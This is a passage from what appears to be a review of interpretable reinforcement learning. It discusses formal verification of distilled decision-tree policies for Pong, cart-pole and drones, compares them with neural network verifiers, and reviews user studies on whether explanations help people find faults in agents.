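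It is much harder to learn how often readers miss a fault. Researchers who see nothing wrong in a tree have little reason to keep testing it, and if they do not, nobody finds out what they missed. A few cases suggest that readers can be too easily satisfied.

In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues looked at a moment when the tree steered right because the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag. They concluded that the agent was choosing the correct action for the right reasons. They may be right, but their evidence is one path through the tree. They also found the Pong tree's fault by reading one path, but that path looked wrong and they tested it.

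Kohler and colleagues may also have missed a fault in their program for Freeway, the road-crossing game. They list Freeway among the games where the most important input makes clear sense. That input is the chicken's own vertical speed, and a sceptical reader might have asked why the cars' positions were not more important. Blüml and colleagues later found that several pixel-based agents could hardly cross the road when the cars stood still. They tested other agents, so this does not prove that Kohler and colleagues' program had the same fault, but stopping the cars would have been an easy way to find out.

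SCoBots' trees also scored much lower in some of Blüml and colleagues' simplified games. Some of these drops may come from shortcuts that a careful reader could have found in the trees, but the evidence for such shortcuts comes from the lower scores, not from reading the trees.

Even a small tree can have a fault that is hard to see. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with only 31 nodes for their simplified Pong, which has a wall in place of the opponent. At ten seconds a test, someone could read the tree in under three minutes. Yet when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers did not identify the region where the tree was choosing a clearly bad action until the verification program had found this starting position and they had worked back from it.

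## Formal verification of extracted trees

The program that found the fault in Bastani and colleagues' simplified Pong tree checked every permitted starting position in one calculation. This is *formal verification*, which either proves that a policy meets a written requirement in every situation the requirement covers or finds a counterexample. Testing alone can't prove this when the state contains continuous quantities, because there are infinitely many starting states to try.

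### Why trees suit proof

An ordinary decision tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold, so the path to a leaf is a list of inequalities, such as "the pole's angle is below 0.02 and the cart's velocity is above 0.5". These inequalities define a box in the state space, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in that box. A tree with 16 leaves divides all possible states into 16 boxes.

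The *dynamics* are the rules by which an action changes the state. If they are linear, or linear within each of a few regions, the next state is a linear function of the current one in each part of each box. A solver such as Z3 can then search for a violation. Z3 takes statements made of inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make them all true. Researchers write statements that describe an episode that breaks the requirement. Any values Z3 finds are a counterexample. If it shows that no values fit, the requirement holds.

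Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, but they have far more pieces. The cart-pole network that Han and colleagues used has only four inputs and 32 hidden units, but these units can divide the state space into up to 41,449 regions, each with its own linear formula. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain that the worst-case effort of an exact search grows exponentially with network size.

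Trees, too, become hard to verify when a proof has to cover many steps. Over ten steps, a 16-leaf tree has about a trillion possible sequences of leaves. Most can never occur, but the solver has to rule them out.

### Toy Pong

In the simplified game, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle at the bottom. The state has five numbers: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (v_x, v_y) and the paddle's position x_p. The paddle can move left, move right or stay, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

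The player should never lose, however long the game lasts. Z3 can't check infinitely many steps, so Bastani and colleagues instead required that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen return there within 40 steps. Each return counts as a new start, so a policy that always meets this requirement can play for ever. They chose 40 steps by assuming that the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, which gives it time to cover the height of the screen twice.

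To encode this, let s_t be the state at step t. For each step, a statement φ_t gives the dynamics under the tree's policy:

φ_t: if s_{t−1} is in region i, then s_t = β_i · s_{t−1}, for every region i

Here β_i holds the fixed numbers of the linear formula for region i. The researchers also simplified the requirement. They considered only balls that start out falling, and required the ball to be rising at some later step, which can happen only if the paddle has hit it. The full statement is then:

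(φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φ₄₀, and the ball starts in the upper half, falling) implies (the ball is rising at some step from 1 to 40)

Z3 looks for values that make the first part true and the second part false.

The network and its 31-node tree both scored a perfect 250 steps, the maximum length of a test game. Z3 still found a counterexample to the tree's correctness, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen.

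The researchers used the counterexample to devise two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other lengthened the paddle from eight units to nine. Z3 proved that the player never loses with either repair, and every check took less than five seconds. Lengthening the paddle changes the game rather than the policy, so only designers who control the equipment can use it.

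### What the proof says about the network

The network did not share this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. If they had planned to deploy the network, the counterexample would have been a false alarm and the proof for the repaired tree would have given no protection, because a proof about a surrogate protects people only if designers deploy that surrogate.

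A counterexample found in the tree is still useful to someone who will deploy the network, because they can run the network from the same starting state and see whether it fails too. Checking whether a proof about the tree also holds for the network is harder, because it requires showing that the two policies agree in every state that matters.

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) point out in *MoËT* that a solver can in principle find the inputs on which two models differ. But comparing a tree with a network requires encoding both for the solver, and they considered direct encodings impractical for networks of any reasonable size. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this problem by converting the network into an equivalent tree. Such a tree generally has to test weighted sums of the inputs instead of single inputs, so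 it may be much harder to read than a distilled tree.

### Robustness and the comparison with Reluplex

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their tree for Atari Pong never loses, because they had no model of that game's dynamics. They instead checked *robustness*, which requires only the policy. A policy is ε-robust at a state if it takes the same action in every state whose values each differ from that state's by at most ε.

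For a tree, one can measure the distance from a given state to the box of every leaf that gives a different action. The shortest of these distances is the largest ε for which the policy is robust at that state. With the 769-node tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

The researchers ran the same check on a network with Reluplex, then a leading verification tool. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It found the distance only to within 0.1, while the tree calculation was accurate to 0.00001.

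The gap is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. The tree's teacher took images as input, so Reluplex checked a separate network that the researchers trained on the tree's seven inputs. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* also argues that the programs for verifying trees and networks differ too much for their running times to reveal much about the policies. Its experiment therefore timed verification only for networks and linear policies, and larger networks took longer to verify.

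Robustness is also a weak requirement. A paddle that never moves is perfectly robust and loses every game.

### Cart-pole

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues knew the dynamics but replaced the true equations with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Under this approximation, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that their three-node tree keeps the pole from tilting too far in the first ten steps. The proof does not cover the remaining 190 steps of an episode.

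They also wanted to prove stability, but neither their network nor its tree was stable. They therefore distilled a new tree from a different teacher, a controller that plans actions with a model of the dynamics and is guaranteed to be stable near the target. Each leaf of the new tree gives a linear formula for the force on the cart.

The proof for this tree uses a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state a number, like its height in a bowl. The number is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must fall continually as the system moves. The researchers found such a function in 3.9 seconds. The proof again uses approximate dynamics, and it shows that the system settles from any state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the target. Cart-pole episodes start with each variable within 0.05 of zero, so the proof may not cover every start.

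### Beyond ten steps

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested what a ten-step proof can miss. Its verifier starts with a box that contains all the starting states. At each step it cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece according to the dynamics and encloses the result in a new box. A "safe" verdict is a proof because the new box contains every state the policy can reach at that step, but the box may also include states the policy can't reach, so an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

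They used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees with up to 128 leaves. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. To check for false alarms, they ran the trees from 100 million random starts, and 20 of the 21 let the pole tilt too far or the cart leave its track.

Three of these trees had nearly perfect average scores and passed the ten-step check. One of the three failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A tester who ran 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing it fail.

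König and colleagues then used counterexamples to improve trees they had trained directly. They traced each violation back ten steps and started half of the new training episodes from those earlier points. The average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Retraining from ordinary starts raised it to at least 85.2, so the counterexamples account for only part of the gain. The verifier usually ran out of memory before it could prove more steps safe. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

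The method worked better on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the state consists of only two numbers. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a tree that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. Ordinary retraining did so in 46 runs.

### Drones that exchange messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* applies the approach to a harder problem, in which five simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send one another short coded messages and try to capture three targets. The researchers distilled each drone's network into a tree, which chose the same action as the network in 97.9 per cent of test states.

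They then translated the trees for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely an event is, not only whether it can happen. Checking all five drones together would have involved too many states, so they checked each pair and added up the pairs' collision probabilities. They represented the other drones by statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. The whole check took 52 minutes, and the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements.

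The researchers planned to use the networks, so they needed to know whether the results carried over. They give a worst-case bound. If the tree and the network disagree in a fraction ε of states and an episode has H steps, then

network's probability of an accident ≤ tree's probability + H × ε

With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, the right-hand side is about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to show that the probability of a collision is below the required 1 per cent, the policies would have to disagree in at most about one state in 28,600. The test set had only 20,000 states, too few to confirm such close agreement.

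The researchers therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes. The table gives some of the results.

| Requirement | Limit | Trees (PRISM) | Networks (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
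| Drones capture all targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures agree closely, partly because only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when drones were near one another. But the evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulation, which the researchers could have run without any trees. They acknowledge that they verified "a probabilistic abstraction, not neural policies directly", and that even the trees' figures are not guaranteed upper limits because of the statistics for the other drones. The results also assume that the drones start in random places, so might not hold if all the drones took off close together.

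### Verifying networks directly

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved greatly since Reluplex. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for such tools, computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds, it splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again.

One of the standard tests in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification, uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that checks on these networks originally took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

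Methods for proving stability have also changed. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of only one way to verify a network's stability, a brute-force search that had made almost no progress on cart-pole after ten minutes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on certifying neural controllers, and *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses alpha-beta-CROWN to search for the largest region in which a guarantee holds.

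Most of these tools check a single decision, according to Marzari and colleagues. They can prove, for example, that a robot never chooses to drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A policy can pass such checks at every step and still cause an accident through small errors that build up. Proofs over many steps have to include the system's dynamics, and researchers have no standard tests for comparing methods that attempt such proofs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that the best solvers still can't handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

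Trees therefore have less of an advantage than they did in 2018, at least for small networks and single decisions. Designers who want to deploy such a network can try to verify it directly, and a proof about a surrogate would be weaker evidence of how the network behaves. If the network is too large to verify, distilling it into a tree solves the problem only if they deploy the tree instead.

### The dynamics and the requirement

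A proof that covers several time steps depends on the accuracy of its model of the dynamics. Engineers can write down equations for a cart and a pole, though friction and worn parts may make the real equipment behave differently. No such equations exist for sepsis patients, and a proof based on estimates from hospital records would be affected by any errors in those estimates.

Someone also has to write the requirement to be verified. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* calls designing checks that cover every risk an open problem, and instead uses 500 random checks per task.

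In the corridor with the coin, the result of verification depends on how the designer words the property. Suppose the designer asks a solver to prove that the policy "go right" reaches the coin from every starting cell. If the 
property fixes the coin in cell 10, where it always was in training, the solver will prove it. If the coin can be in any cell, the solver will find a counterexample, such as an agent in cell 6 and a coin in cell 3. The designer has to realise that the coin might move, but can leave it to the solver to find a position that causes trouble.

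A requirement, like a reward, can leave out something the designers want. The ten-step proof for cart-pole showed only that the pole stays nearly upright, so extending it to the whole episode would not have ruled out constant swaying.

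## Experiments with human readers

In most cases where someone found a fault by reading a decision tree, that person had helped build the tree. Experiments with outsiders can show whether an explanation helps anyone else find a fault, but in a survey, Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning.

### Naming an agent's goal

In October 2025, Mark Towers and colleagues published *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, which tests whether people can identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible.

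The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed them moments from the game, each with an explanation of an agent's decision. People then chose the agent's goal from the four possible goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. In the table, "confident answers" are those for which people said they were confident or very confident.

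| What people saw | Correct answers | Correct among confident answers | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video gave results clearly above chance for all four goals. The forecast of rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to die, which people identified 50.5 per cent of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal; for example, people most often thought the agent that was trying to die was trying to eat dots.

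A designer would most want to catch the agent whose goal is to lose. Even with the video, only 45 of 100 answers about that agent were right.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38 per cent of those were right, compared with 35 per cent of all answers. When people were given descriptions of the next action, only 21 per cent of their "very confident" answers were right. They rated their understanding almost as highly with these descriptions as with the video, although they did far worse with the descriptions.

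The study had no group that saw the game without an explanation, and it didn't check whether people were still paying attention. Towers and colleagues also note that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly, which would make those goals harder to recognise. None of the explanations was a decision tree. The most successful one let people watch the agent act, so the result doesn't support reading a policy instead of watching it.

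### Four outcomes

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers often call an explanation successful because people liked it. They recommend testing people on tasks with a right answer, such as predicting an agent's next action or naming its goal. Catching a fault is a separate task, and an explanation that helps people with one of these tasks may not help them with another.

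Someone who reads the tree for "go right" in the corridor with the coin can predict every action correctly, and may like the tree because it is short. They may also recognise that the agent is heading for the right-hand end. But they catch the fault only if they realise that the designers wanted the agent to fetch the coin.

Predicting the next action is the easiest of these abilities to test, but Gyevnar and Towers doubt its practical value. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who can predict them one at a time may still not know what the goal is.

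### Ratings

Some of the evidence for readable policies consists only of ratings. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods. INTERPRETER scored highest on all three questions, including one about whether people could check that the agent chose the right action for the right reasons.

The researchers did not report whether anyone had succeeded in making such a check. They could have asked about the shortcut in their own Pong program. A practitioner could have given that program the highest rating without noticing the shortcut.

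In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) asked fifteen people to work out by hand what a cart-pole policy would do in each of five states. The participants used a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network whose weights the researchers had simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both more highly. After seeing the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

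This is good evidence that a small tree is easier to follow than even a simplified network. But the researchers reported ratings and times, not how many answers were correct. The policies also had no known fault for people to find.

### Predicting the next action

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested explanations based on a surrogate tree. Their agents were a medic and an engineer in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The researchers distilled each agent's behaviour into a tree and had a language model turn the tree's path for one decision into a short explanation. Twenty-nine people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation.

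People's odds of answering correctly were about 4 times as high with the language model's explanation as with none. The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. If people were right half the time without an explanation, that would raise their accuracy to 80 per cent. The language model's explanations worked about as well as those written by a human expert.

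The odds were also 18 times as high with the language model's explanation as with the path itself, which the researchers had put into words with a fixed template. Given both figures, the bare path may have been worse than no explanation. A list of a tree's conditions may be of little use to readers like these, mostly university students, until somebody interprets it.

A language model that interprets the path can add false statements. Zhang and colleagues asked people to mark anything false or illogical, and found no significant relation between what people marked and what was false. Someone who reads only the prose could therefore be misled about the tree, which may itself be an inaccurate copy of the agent.

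People's preferences were also a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They liked explanations based on examples of the agent's behaviour about as much as those based on the tree, although they predicted far better with the tree. In interviews, some admitted to liking an explanation they knew did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a different agent.

More information about an agent does not always help people predict its actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people with no background in AI study an agent in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, people predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Some also saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the agent's expected rewards for each action, some saw both, and some saw neither.

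At the end, people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent's reasoning better than those who had seen neither. But at three of the 14 points, they made the least accurate predictions of any group, and those without explanations made the most accurate. Some people who had seen both kinds said the information was confusing, and as a group they ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

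### Understanding a strategy and choosing an agent

A *counterfactual image* is an altered picture of a scene, meant to show what would have to be different for the agent to choose another action. For example, if a Pac-Man agent turns away from a pill but would go for it in a version of the picture without the ghost, it was probably avoiding the ghost. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such images help people understand three Pac-Man agents with different rewards.

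Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent and could score up to three points. The average score was 0.8 without counterfactual images and 1.65 with those made by the researchers' new method. This is a considerable improvement, especially since the counterfactual images led the agents to choose the intended action in only about half of cases.

The same people then chose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The images made no significant difference here. Huber and colleagues suggest that to judge which agent suited the task, people needed to know more about the game as well as the agent's goal. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

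People who saw the images were no more satisfied than those who did not. Those who saw images from an older method were significantly less satisfied, though their average understanding score of 1.18 was also higher than the score without images.

### Explaining a failure that people can see

Designers often know that an agent has failed and want to find out why. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested explanations for this purpose with 60 people and a simulated driver that sometimes crashed. Two groups each studied ten crashes with explanations. One group's explanations identified an earlier action to change and gave a better alternative, while the other group's only identified the action. Both groups then had to say, without explanations, what the driver should have done differently in new crashes.

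People who had seen the fuller explanations identified the action to change in 42.59 per cent of cases, against 42.22 per cent for the other group. If each group had 30 people, that is a difference of one answer in 270. People with the fuller explanations gave the right correction in 17.03 per cent of cases, against 18.5 per cent for the other group. But they rated their explanations as more useful, more detailed and easier to act on, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. The study had no group without explanations, so it is possible that neither kind helped.

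Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) had much better results in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their agent made coffee in a game, using odd ingredients such as lava. The researchers trained it in a fixed layout, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent would fail or work inefficiently. Seventy people watched videos of the agent and tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

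Thirty-seven of the 70 participants also saw images of the surroundings in which the agent would have taken the right action. A model trained alongside the agent generated these images. The participants who saw them answered correctly 64.86 per cent of the time, compared with 26.52 per cent for the other 33.

| Change to the surroundings | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant object removed | 27% | 3% |
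| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |

Unlike Gajcin and Dusparic's participants, these people could see the explanation when they answered. Their task was also closer to comparing two pictures, since the images showed the surroundings the agent expected. They were looking for a change in the surroundings, and the researchers did not ask them to find the fault deliberately put in the policy, which had memorised a single layout.

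Explanations may also help people repair faults they already know about. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), Christian Arzate Cruz and Takeo Igarashi asked people to fix three bugs in an agent that played a Mario game. They took about 25 minutes on average, and only one person failed to fix one of the bugs. Some people also fixed other bugs, which they must have noticed on their own.

### Catching a hidden fault

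The experiment closest to a blind test is by Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, but one could not see its own ship. The agents' average scores were almost equal, so comparing them didn't reveal the fault.

Sixty people who were not machine learning experts watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunction and asked which one it was and which of four kinds of object it could not see. The participants then studied 20 scenes with counterfactual images and answered again. Half of the participants saw images generated by a network, and the other half saw real frames from earlier games, chosen because the agent had been in a similar internal state but had acted differently.

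| | Generated images | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the faulty agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the fault after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Nobody had named the fault correctly after watching the videos, so the generated images let people see something they had missed in the agent's play. Guessing would get both answers right 12.5 per cent of the time, and people did hardly better with the real frames. Those frames often differed from the original scene in many ways at once, and people could not tell which differences mattered.

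The generated images were not very faithful to the agents. When Huber and colleagues tested the same method on the same two agents, the images produced the intended action less than a fifth of the time. The images still revealed the fault, because the blind agent's ship never moved in them. An explanation can therefore be wrong in most of its details and still reveal a particular fault, although nobody could know in advance that it would.

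The fault also suited the method, because an object that never changes is easy to notice in a series of altered images. Olson and colleagues wanted a fault that was hard to see without the images. They rejected several other kinds of blindness, some of them because people could easily spot them in the agent's play. A misgeneralised goal might be harder to find this way, because an agent can see the objects and still pursue the wrong one.

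Participants in a study by Anderson and colleagues noticed a fault that apparently nobody had planted. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned to do this while it was still choosing some actions at random, which sometimes led it to attack friendly units. It kept predicting the penalties after training, although the random attacks had stopped.

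Eight of the 124 people mentioned this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly one in eight of those who saw the bars. The researchers had asked people to describe how the agent made decisions, not to look for faults, so more might have found it if they had been looking. But designers who don't suspect a fault wouldn't be looking for one either.

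### A blind trial with trees

Nobody appears to have run a trial in which people read decision trees without knowing whether the policies were faulty. Olson and colleagues' participants knew that exactly one of two agents had a fault, and they had a list of four possible faults. Engineers checking a policy before deployment usually have no second policy to compare it with and no list of possible faults, and they don't know whether it has any.

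A blind trial could use pairs of policies that perform equally well in training, with a fault in only one of each pair. Marton and colleagues already have such a pair for DistShift, consisting of the tree that follows the wall and the one they retrained with random layouts. Readers would judge each policy separately, without knowing how many were faulty, and explain what they thought was wrong. One group would get only the tree, another would get only videos, and a third would get the same amount of time to run tests in the simulator. The third group is needed to show whether reading the tree reveals anything that testing would miss.

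The faults should include some that rarely show. The agents in *ASQ-IT* (2023) are a useful model because each combines two driving policies and changes its behaviour after a trigger event. Eight people looked for the faults with a search tool, and five used a summary of important moments. These groups were too small for a reliable comparison. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) explains that the tool finds clips matching a description, such as a car that starts in the top lane and ends in the bottom one. This is useful for checking a suspicion, but the user must already have one.

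The trial would also have to count false alarms. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) asked people to report abnormal behaviour and measured what share of the abnormal decisions they caught and what share of their reports were mistaken. It also changed the reported decisions and measured whether the agent performed better.

Suppose readers flag 80 per cent of faulty trees and 30 per cent of sound ones, and one policy in 20 is faulty. Out of 1,000 policies, readers would flag 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 285 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one flagged policy in eight would have a fault. That could be good enough if designers test the flagged policies again, but not if they discard them.

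For surrogates, the trial should score readers' verdicts against the network that designers would deploy, since the tree may not share its faults.
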